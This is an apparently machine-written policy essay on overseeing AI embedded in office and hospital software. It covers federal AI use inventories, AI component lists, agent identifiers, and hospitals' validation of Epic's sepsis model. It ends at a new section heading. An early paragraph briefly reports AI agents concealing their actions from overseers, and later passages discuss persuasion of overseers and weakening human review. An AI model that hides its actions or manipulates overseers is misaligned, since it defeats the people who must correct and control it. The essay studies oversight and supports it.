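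In their original essay, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that market forces would drive companies to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. They now write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. In 2025 they expected automated tools for finding software weaknesses to favour defenders, but they now think it plausible that AI agents will upset that balance.

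They believe the incidents also support their claim that dangerous behaviour will emerge gradually enough for people to respond. The agents hid their actions clumsily, and people noticed while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would have discussed an agent that hid well. The incidents also involved developers' own agents, many of them under evaluation, so they provide little direct evidence about office software. They are evidence against assuming that companies with strong reasons to be careful will be careful.

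The forecast of slow adoption remains plausible, but one year is too short to test a prediction about decades. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians in November, described the adoption of generative AI as so ordinary that it was "boring". That is one observer's judgement, and embedded AI is easy to undercount. For example, a recruiter who doesn't know that a model produces her match figures would say in a survey that she doesn't use AI at work.

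Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for control because an AI that could talk its overseers into anything would be hard to oversee. The blogger Scott Alexander objects that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they are comparing AI with trained teams who use computers, and that biology does not set the limit on what such teams can do. They also admit that they have not decided how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience, which makes the predictions hard to score.

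Alexander's deeper disagreement is about AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles to using powerful AI lie outside it, in regulation and in how organisations work, so a better design would not remove them. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the continuing popularity of their thesis mainly to people wanting it to be true. A more serious difficulty is that slow adoption does not guarantee control, since gradual disempowerment would itself be a slow loss of control.

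Kapoor and Narayanan now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies are run. Both proposals would put more responsibility on developers, who already bear much of it under the supplier view.

### Rules on paper and control in practice

Existing rules help only if organisations can carry them out. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, suggests that more regulation can leave organisations with less control over their AI. A bank might respond to new rules by giving its compliance, legal and data departments some authority over a lending model, leaving it unclear who makes the final decision. It may also create bodies that are only symbolic, such as an advisory committee that cannot veto anything. The bank buys its models from vendors, which update them in ways it cannot fully observe,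 but it still has to answer to the regulator for the results.

Frimpong has not tested this hypothesis. The point about vendors is the most convincing, but it does not depend on regulation, since a bank that bought the same model in an unregulated market would be just as dependent on its vendor. Regulation could help by giving banks a reason to insist on logs and an off switch in the contract. A useful test would compare how quickly similar organisations under lighter and heavier rules can stop a faulty system.

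Staff can also lose the ability to judge what they are supposed to oversee. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people keep this ability through practice, and that AI now does the work that would have given them that practice. A recruiter who has read thousands of CVs has some idea of what a ranked list might miss, but a successor who has only worked from ranked lists may not. Unless the company requires staff to screen some CVs without AI, their approval will become a less reliable check each year.

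### Control in private hands

Critics including Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, have objected to the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor say they never meant that AI would be harmless, and they list inequality and concentrated power among its important risks. But calling a technology normal does not specify who owns it, and scholars of private power think ownership is the main issue.

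This argument rests on much the same facts as the supplier view. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of hearings on AI oversight, cites a finding that nearly every AI start-up and research lab depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power and access to customers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how a company that owns a cloud platform can reserve scarce chips, offer credits to developers and build its own model into software it already sells. On this account, embedding AI is one way a large company extends its power.

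The paper calls that power dangerous even where no company has a monopoly, and adds that a more competitive market would still depend on advanced chips, large clouds and established ways to reach customers. Downloadable models therefore give a small firm less independence than they seem to, because it can copy the weights for free but may still have to rent the machines to run them. The normal-technology camp has begun to worry about dependence too. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes one from July 2026 by Narayanan and Akash Kapur on the risk that AI will lock businesses in.

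According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a dominant supplier can ration capacity, set licence terms, change the interface that other software relies on, or refuse a customer. Herrera calls infrastructure a gatekeeping layer because access to it determines who can build AI and on what conditions.

Public bodies can be in the same position as the haulage company. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (2026) concerns services that supply climate information for decisions affecting public safety. Their data are largely open, but a few private companies, mostly outside Europe, supply the AI models and cloud hosting they increasingly need, and these companies can change their terms of service unilaterally. The paper finds that neither the EU's AI Act nor research on governing climate services addresses this dependence.

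Suppliers also influence what outsiders can learn about AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that companies' terms for access to models and computing power affect who can produce credible evidence about those models. It cites work by Whittaker on researchers who depend on the industry's infrastructure and face pressures that compromise their independence, even without censorship. A regulator that had to rely on a developer's logs would have a similar problem.

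The Fable shutdown is less reassuring from this angle. A customer abroad lost the model because a foreign government gave an order and a private company carried it out. The customer had no say in either decision. But the company was not acting freely, which complicates the private-power view. Suppliers also depend on one another. American cloud companies need Asian chip factories, which in turn need foreign equipment and materials. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* therefore warns against equating digital sovereignty, a society's control over the technology it relies on, with doing without foreign suppliers. Moving the power to shut off the AI from a company to a ministry would not be enough. People who depend on the AI would also need rules about when either may use that power, and some way to object.

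### Six disputed questions

The pessimists and their three groups of critics expect different answers to the following questions:

1. Can overseers find the AI? The supplier view counts on logs at the developer or host, and the normal-technology view counts on organisations knowing what their software contains. A downloaded model that arrives in a routine update could escape both.
2. Do users check what it produces? Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on audits and monitoring by deployers. If staff follow the output without looking, or can no longer tell when it is wrong, moving control down the supply chain achieves little.
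3. Can an organisation remove it? Anthropic showed that a supplier can withdraw a model. Whether customers can carry on working afterwards is a separate matter, and the pessimists expect many of them to be too dependent to try.
4. Who answers for harm? Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. The problem of many hands could still let each party pass the blame to another.
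5. Who can bargain over it? A single deployer may have to accept a supplier's terms or go without. For news publishers, which cannot bargain collectively with AI companies, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the law could require negotiation. The private-power view implies that many other groups need something similar, while Critch's argument about competition suggests that a deal with one supplier may only send business to its rivals.
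6. Is it enough to supervise a few suppliers? EU financial regulators can already designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. Where thousands of products call a shared model, such supervision could affect all of them at once, but it would miss downloaded copies and would not reveal whether one company's match list treats its applicants fairly.

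## Finding embedded AI through inventories and identifiers

The US government has been trying since 2020 to find the AI in its own departments. That year, President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the annual inventory into law. Agencies have auditors, a common form and a central office that sets the rules, so their experience shows what an inventory can find under fairly favorable conditions.

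### What agencies have to list

OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) generally required individual entries for embedded AI as well as for standalone tools. A year later, OMB decided it was "impracticable" to require an individual entry for every use of AI in commercial off-the-shelf products. It listed twenty common uses that agencies may report collectively, including transcribing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, writing code, running cybersecurity controls and unlocking phones by face.

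A collective entry gives little detail. *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), a form completed by OSHRC, a small workplace-safety tribunal, has columns for whether the agency uses AI for each purpose, the product's name and a rough number of users. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only "Y", "M365 Copilot" and "1-100" for drafting documents. This shows that the agency uses the product, but not which model it runs, which files it can reach or how much anyone relies on the drafts.

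Agencies must still give every high-impact use its own entry, even if the AI came as part of an ordinary product. OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), calls AI high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo applies to the AI function, not the whole system around it.

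OMB reasonably wanted to keep the paperwork light so that agencies could concentrate on these riskier uses. But someone has to know what a feature does before deciding whether it is high-impact, and an inventory is supposed to provide that information.

The phrase "principal basis" also fits embedded AI poorly, because such AI is often one input among several. The 2024 rules covered AI that controls or significantly influences an outcome. Under the newer wording, a federal recruiter with a match list could argue that she makes the decision herself. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) traced more than 1,000 uses from one year's inventory to the next. Most uses labeled higher-risk kept the label, but 32 lost it. In more than half of these downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer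 scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, has suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would include the match list, but it would also add many more entries to the inventories.

The rules for buying AI leave out more. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". The exclusion comes from an act of Congress. Under OMB's test for it, the product must be widely available to the public and have substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably meet both conditions, but one used mainly for its AI would not.

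Suppose a federal agency bought the haulage company's personnel software. If the software is on general sale, the purchasing memo would probably not cover it, because it also handles payroll and holidays. The memo's protections, such as a ban on training commercial models with agency data without consent, would then not automatically apply. But the match list could be a high-impact use that the agency has to describe in its inventory. In that case, the agency would have to describe the AI to the public without having negotiated for the information it needs to do so.

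The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit inventories, so the federal totals could not have shown the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic's Claude.

### What the totals show

Published totals for 2024 differ because some agencies reported late. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses on 17 December, which some reports rounded to 1,700, and 2,133 five weeks later. The additional 376 uses came from the Justice Department (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16).

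| Inventory | Uses | Agencies | Uses with a higher-risk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as of 17 December 2024 | 1,757 | 37 | 227 |
| 2024, as of 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 41 | 351 |
| 2025, as of April 2026 | 3,611 | 41 or 56 | 445 |

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase in a year, but uses the incomplete December 2024 list as its baseline. Compared with the fuller 2024 count of 2,133, the increase is 69%. Government Executive counts 56 agencies that submitted something, while Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. Agencies like the International Trade Commission, which had only collective entries to report, may explain the difference.

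Part of the 69% increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency had started to include research projects and had not greatly changed its use of AI. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%. Collective reporting has the opposite effect because agencies no longer have to count ordinary office features one by one, so growth in those features may not appear in the total.

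Only 1,818 of the 3,611 listed uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). One entry may describe an experiment by three people and another an assistant available to thousands of staff. The totals show which departments have looked for AI and how many uses they are prepared to call risky. They cannot show how much of the government's AI is embedded, because the 2025 form has no question about this. They also don't show whether staff check the AI's output, which surveys of hospitals come closer to measuring.

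Some agencies do not give each AI use in their inventories a lasting identification number, so nobody can reliably track it from year to year. Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the risk-management information that OMB requires.

### What auditors found outside the lists

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) inventory of AI uses in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS had published 49 uses in December 2024, while its internal list contained 107. Agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research, so the gap is not in itself a failing.

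But auditors also found AI missing from the internal list. The IRS pays the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometrics, and officials said they had not known that ID.me used AI to do it. Criminal investigators had left out several tools for gathering evidence online, partly because they thought OMB's rules on commercial products were unclear. A project to spot possible insider threats began in November 2022 but did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

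The IRS had not checked thousands of contracting documents for AI. A keyword search would help but would miss some cases, because contracts tend to describe the result an agency wants rather than the technology that produces it. GAO noted that the IRS already had contract software with an AI feature for full-text search, and that it was listed in the inventory.

Similarly, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The model could flag a loan as fraudulent. Managers maintained that the project was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed.

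At both agencies, someone had at least signed a contract for the service. A feature added to software the agency already owns leaves fewer records.

### How embedded features arrive unnoticed

Nick Marinos, a GAO official, explained in GovCIO's *Agencies Need Real-Time Visibility to Keep Pace With AI Risks* that some companies added AI to their software automatically, and agencies struggle to track these additions. Officials had told GAO that, because of this, they were not confident in their own totals. In a review of how agencies acquire AI, GAO also found that some suppliers introduced AI to agencies that had not required it. An inventory compiled from new contracts and project approvals can miss AI added through an update, because the update may need neither.

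Many people never decide to switch on the AI in their software. Microsoft, for example, lets employees use a personal Copilot on work documents. This is on by default for commercial customers, though their administrators can turn it off with one policy, and it is always off for US government customers. The same office program may therefore have this AI at a haulage company but not at a federal agency.

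A vendor can change what a setting does after an administrator has chosen it. In an August 2026 notice, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that two older controls would stop restricting Copilot Chat in its mobile app and that administrators did not need to do anything. An administrator who relied on either control and missed the notice would have been wrong about where the assistant was available.

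A new standalone product usually needs its own account and somebody's approval to read company files, and that request gives overseers a chance to notice the product. An assistant embedded in an existing program can instead act with the permissions of its user. Microsoft presents this as a safeguard, because Copilot cannot retrieve anything the employee could not already open.

The safeguard depends on the employee's permissions being sensible to begin with. Suppose the recruiter's account can open 20,000 files, but she uses only about 200. The rest include old disciplinary records in a shared folder she has never heard of. An assistant that can search everything she can open might quote one of those records in answer to an innocent question about a former driver. A review of permissions would show no change, because nobody has granted any new access. If the assistant's actions are logged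 under her name, a later investigator might not be able to tell them from her own.

Security approval can also miss embedded AI. Federal systems need an authorisation to operate, and agencies state on OMB's inventory form whether each use of AI has one and for which system. For an embedded feature, an agency could presumably name the parent product, whose authorisation may predate the AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the Agriculture Department's inspector general found no authorisation at all for 73 of 82 identified AI uses.

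More frequent inventories would help with updates. Willie Hicks of Dynatrace, a company that sells monitoring software, has called for agencies to revise their inventories in near real time. But a computer can keep an inventory current only if something in the product indicates that AI is present.

### Component lists for AI products

Software makers can already supply a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, customers can search their lists to see which products contain it. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets, with details such as their versions, suppliers and licences.

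For the match list, the integrator would provide a file naming the model and its developer. The haulage company would store the file with those for its other software. When the integrator replaced the model, it would issue a new file, and the company could see that its three years of hiring records described the old one. If researchers then found that the new model marked down applicants with gaps in their employment, the company could search its files for that model and find every affected product, including some it had not thought of as AI.

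CycloneDX, a widely used standard for component lists, added a way to describe machine-learning models in 2023, and its main alternative, SPDX, added one in 2024. But OMB's 2025 form for federal reporting has fields only for the vendor's name and a description of the data behind the model, and none for the model's name, its version or a component list. The purchasing memo encourages agencies to obtain documentation from vendors and lets each agency decide when to require vendors to disclose AI that the agency did not request.

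A component list would miss a good deal even if every supplier provided one:

- A developer may change a model on its own service while keeping the same name, and the integrator's file would then be out of date without the integrator knowing.
- The integrator's instructions to the model can affect the ranking as much as the model does, and a list of models and datasets need not include them.
- Two employers with identical files may use the software very differently. One ignores the match column, and the other rejects everyone below a certain figure.

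The customer also has to trust the supplier to fill in the file honestly. An integrator may treat its choice of model as a trade secret, and a small customer has few ways to check.

### Identifiers and logs for agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring for AI agents. An identifier accompanies an agent's messages or requests so recipients can tell that an AI sent them. More detailed identifiers also show which agent it was and who was using it. A log records what the agent did so investigators can reconstruct events.

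The integrator might upgrade the match list to an agent that also books interviews. If the agent inherits the recruiter's permissions, the calendar system might record every booking as hers. An identifier would distinguish the agent's bookings from the recruiter's, and the company could use a log to see which scores led to them. If the agent cancelled forty interviews overnight, the company could find out which ones and contact the applicants.

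In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues extended the idea to shared systems outside the agents. One such system would tie an agent to a person or company legally answerable for it. Others would certify facts about an agent, collect incident reports, or undo an agent's actions. These systems work only if enough parties adopt them. Someone who runs an agent on their own machines can leave the identifier off, and enforcement would then depend on the websites and services it visits refusing unidentified visitors. Detailed logs also contain private information and give power to whoever holds them.

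Some parts of a system for identifying AI agents are in use or under development. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, has each agent publish a "card" that describes what it can do and how to connect to it. The agent's own provider writes the card, so the card does not prove that the description is true. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on agents' identity and security. A standard would let different companies' identifiers work together, but somebody would still have to require companies to use them.

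Rules on keeping logs are weaker than the proposals assume. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the EU has postponed that duty. In the United States, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether an audit trail counts as one depends on circumstances, such as whether the agency relied on the material in making a decision. If it does not count, federal records law does not require the agency to preserve it.

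The federal inventory has also become less useful for finding agents. According to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*, OMB's 2025 form dropped a question about whether a higher-risk tool can act without human intervention.

Identifiers would not help with the original match list, because it doesn't contact anyone or book anything. It shows the recruiter a column of figures, and she then sends the rejection letters under her own name. Much of the AI in office software similarly affects others through the person who reads its output.

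Overseers could reach such cases by starting from the decision instead of the software. Canada launched a register of government AI in 2025 that resembles the American one. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points out that Canada also has an older directive on automated systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. Officials must score the risks of such a system and consult certain stakeholders from the time they conceive it. A similar rule could apply to a ranked list whether the AI arrived by contract or by update, provided the rule covers software that advises a decision-maker as well as software that decides. Officials would still have to notice that an update had added a model to rank the list.

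## How hospitals check the AI built into their records software

Hospitals offer an unusually good test of whether a deployer can oversee AI that a vendor supplies inside essential software. They usually learn within days which patients fell ill, so they can compare predictions with outcomes, which the haulage company cannot do for applicants it turned away. Hospitals also report in national surveys whether they make such comparisons.

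### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, released its first model for predicting sepsis. Every 15 minutes the model scored each patient's risk, and the software alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, Epic did not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, and no formal system monitored the tool's performance across hospitals.

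Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, Michigan Medicine, between December 2018 and October 2019. They left out scores that came after a clinician had already begun to act, and the AUROC fell to 0.63. They also counted alerts at a threshold within Epic's recommended range:

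- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model flagged 843 of them and missed 1,709, or 67%.
- It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 12% of those alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.
- In 183 stays, it flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alert could have helped most. Pew describes them as 7% of the patients whose antibiotics came late, but they are 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

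University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between the two AUROC figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study, which found the model no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients had tests or treatment. An order for antibiotics is a strong sign that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that uses such orders can score well without giving the doctor any new information.

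Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports the company's response that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team but not ordinary doctors and nurses, and that each hospital has to tune the model for its own staff. That is a fair point about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. It also would not have changed the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that was of little use to hospitals.

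Results also vary greatly between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside tests of several Epic tools. The first sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65, but across nine hospitals in one study it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's index of patients who are getting worse did about as well as Epic had reported (0.79 against 0.80), but its end-of-life model did much worse (0.76 against 0.89).

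### What Epic changed

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), that it began work on a new model in February 2021, some months before the Michigan results appeared. Hospitals can retrain the new model, released in 2022, on their own past patients, while the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere. Epic also replaced the billing codes with a standard clinical definition of sepsis, which looks for signs of failing organs around the time of a suspected infection.

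*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four large health systems. The second version did better at all four.

| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

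Even with the new version, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases than it expected, and nothing on the screen would have shown this.

The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. Because doctors could see the alerts, the accuracy figures are harder to interpret. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis counts these orders as evidence of infection, so an alert can raise its own chance of being counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals adopted the new model, which suggests the effect was small. The study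 did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one, about three years after Epic replaced it. So a vendor can fix a faulty model without the fix reaching every patient.

### How many hospitals check

The American Hospital Association regularly surveys hospitals about their technology and asks the person who knows most about it to answer. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed replies from 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and found that 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals with models, 79% had some from their records vendor, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias, such as more false alarms for one racial group than another. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* repeats the figures for accuracy and bias checks but mistakenly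 describes all 2,425 hospitals as users of predictive models.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal certification programme for records software. Its brief on the 2024 survey reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their records software. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated the AI for accuracy and 74% for bias.

A jump from 61% to 82% in one year would be impressive, but the two figures count different things. The 82% includes hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Nong and colleagues' figures are close to the ones ONC gives for hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2023. The survey used the same scale in both years, so ONC could make a fairer comparison:

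| Hospitals with predictive AI that had checked it on their own data | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |

The number of hospitals checking their AI barely rose from 2023 to 2024, but more of them checked most of the AI they used, which is a modest improvement.

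Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, also used the 2024 survey but included hospitals whose models ran outside the records software. They looked at three checks: accuracy, bias, and monitoring after a model goes into use. About a third of hospitals with predictive models did none of these for most of their models, and 47% did all three.

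The replies are limited evidence, partly because only about half the hospitals answered the 2024 survey. A hospital could also say it had evaluated accuracy whether it had run a study like Michigan's or one quick test. Among respondents, 15% did not know whether their hospital had checked accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had checked for bias. If ONC counted these people in its totals, as its notes suggest, then only about 3% said outright that their hospital had checked no model for accuracy, far fewer than the share who did not know.

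The newest survey shows hospitals adding AI that is harder to check. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed replies from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. Generative AI, which writes text such as notes and summaries, was running inside the records software of 61% of hospitals, up from 32% a year earlier. Its most common use was writing up recorded conversations between doctors and patients. They give no figures on checking, so the survey doesn't show whether checking has kept pace. They also found predictive AI inside the records software of 57% of hospitals, against 71% the year before, but this is not evidence of a decline because the questions changed.

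A hospital can eventually count how many sepsis alerts were right, but omissions in AI-written discharge summaries are harder to count. A summary can leave out a crucial drug even if every sentence in it is accurate, and a hospital would need people to compare summaries with full records to find out how often that happens.

### Several overseers for one model

In 2024, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI said more than one body was accountable for evaluating it, and 38% named four or five. Hospitals most often named a special committee for predictive models (66%) and department heads (60%), and some 55% named a senior executive.

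ONC compares this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same financial models. The comparison works if each body has its own job. For example, a committee might test the sepsis model before launch, the emergency department might count false alarms each month, and an executive might decide whether to keep it. If they all share responsibility for evaluating the model without separate tasks, each can assume that another has done it, which creates the problem of many hands inside a single hospital. The survey did not cover how the bodies divide the work or which of them could switch a model off.

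Thompson's remedy of naming overseers in advance would suit hospitals. A hospital could keep its committees and still name one executive who must know the date and findings of each model's last test, and who could also answer the survey.

### Which hospitals check least

Independent hospitals check the accuracy of their predictive AI less than hospitals in larger systems do, and the gap grew between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 44% of independent hospitals with predictive AI had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, compared with 66% of hospitals in systems. In 2024, the figures were 41% and 76%.

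| Share checking all or most models in 2024 | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a larger system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Uses the leading records vendor (Epic) | 80% | 64% |
| Uses another vendor | 52% | 45% |

These groups overlap, so the table cannot show whether Epic's customers check more because Epic helps them or because they tend to be larger and richer. Critical access hospitals, which have fewer than 25 beds and are far from other hospitals, also check less than average, as do government-owned hospitals.

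Small hospitals have too few cases, as well as too few staff, to check a model easily. For example, a rural hospital might admit 600 patients a year, of whom 24 develop sepsis. If the model's true detection rate is 60%, chance alone could put the rate the hospital measures that year anywhere between about 40% and 80%. The hospital would need several years of records to tell a good model from a mediocre one, and the vendor might replace the model in the meantime. Small hospitals could pool their results, but they or the vendor would have to organise it.

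### What vendors have to disclose

A hospital that cannot test a model has to rely on what the vendor says about it. From January 2025, a rule from ONC (2024) required vendors whose certified software offered a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). These included who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it learned from, how well it performed and what its known risks were. Vendors also had to manage those risks. Hospitals have a strong reason to buy certified software because they rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

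The federal government is now ending these duties. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 requirements for certification and revising another to drop the AI disclosures, often called "model cards". The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that it was much milder than the proposal and removed only 14 requirements. But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that it eliminated the model cards.

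Most of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) was due to take effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, and the rest on 1 January 2027. In early December, the duty to disclose was therefore still formally in force but would end within weeks.

ONC proposed removing the disclosures because nobody had shown that they helped patients and because removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation*. The sepsis model is some evidence for the first reason. Epic already had an information sheet that included an AUROC, and the figure gave hospitals too much confidence. But a sheet that also explained how Epic had defined sepsis would have given a careful reader grounds for doubt. The disclosures were also in force for less than two years, which is not long to show a benefit to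 patients.

Once vendors no longer have to provide these facts, they may still do so if customers ask. A large health system that gets no answer can test the model itself, but an independent rural hospital often can't, so it loses the most from the change.

### How human review weakens

A hospital can test how often a model is wrong, but a nurse or doctor still has to catch the errors in individual cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it. They write about AI agents and draw on existing research rather than a new experiment.

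Agents are hard to oversee partly because of how developers design them. The user has to supervise the agent while doing her own work. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them, and asks for her approval so often that she stops paying attention to what she approves. People also tend to accept a machine's wrong suggestions, especially if they see them before forming their own view.

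The other part is lost skill, as with the recruiter who has only worked from ranked lists. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation", because the rare cases left to people are the ones that need the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the AI did well, so if a tired reviewer approves a confident summary without checking it, training can lead the AI to write more summaries like it, which people check even less. They have not shown that this happens.

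The evidence on review is thin in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI either tests people on artificial tasks or is largely conceptual. Some of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite also comes from settings very different from a hospital ward, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI.

Their argument fits AI-drafted text better than it fits sepsis scores. A sepsis score is a single number, and staff stop responding to its alerts mainly because most of them are false. With drafted text, a busy nurse can approve a fluent summary in seconds. In 2025, 34% of hospitals used AI to write discharge summaries and 33% used it to summarise records for handovers between nurses.

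Mitchell and colleagues propose changes for both developers and deployers, including the following:

- Reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's.
- The software makes them verify a consequential action before it goes ahead.
- Managers plant known errors in the AI's output. If reviewers miss them, they get a break, a different task or more training.
- Staff regularly do the underlying work without AI.
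- Nobody reviews output if they benefit from its approval, and managers drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

If doctors recorded whether they suspected sepsis before they saw the model's score, the hospital could measure what the model adds to their own judgement. The Michigan researchers had to infer doctors' suspicions from the timing of tests and treatment.

But any extra step takes time. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in deaths. A compulsory pause therefore makes more sense for a discharge summary than for a sepsis alert. Planted errors would have to go into practice records, since a false entry in a real patient's record could harm the patient. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance,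 and that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. This reply is convincing for an agent that orders tests or changes prescriptions. It is weaker for a sepsis score, which a nurse can learn to judge from experience if the hospital tells her afterwards which alerts were right.

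## Removing embedded AI and keeping a fallback

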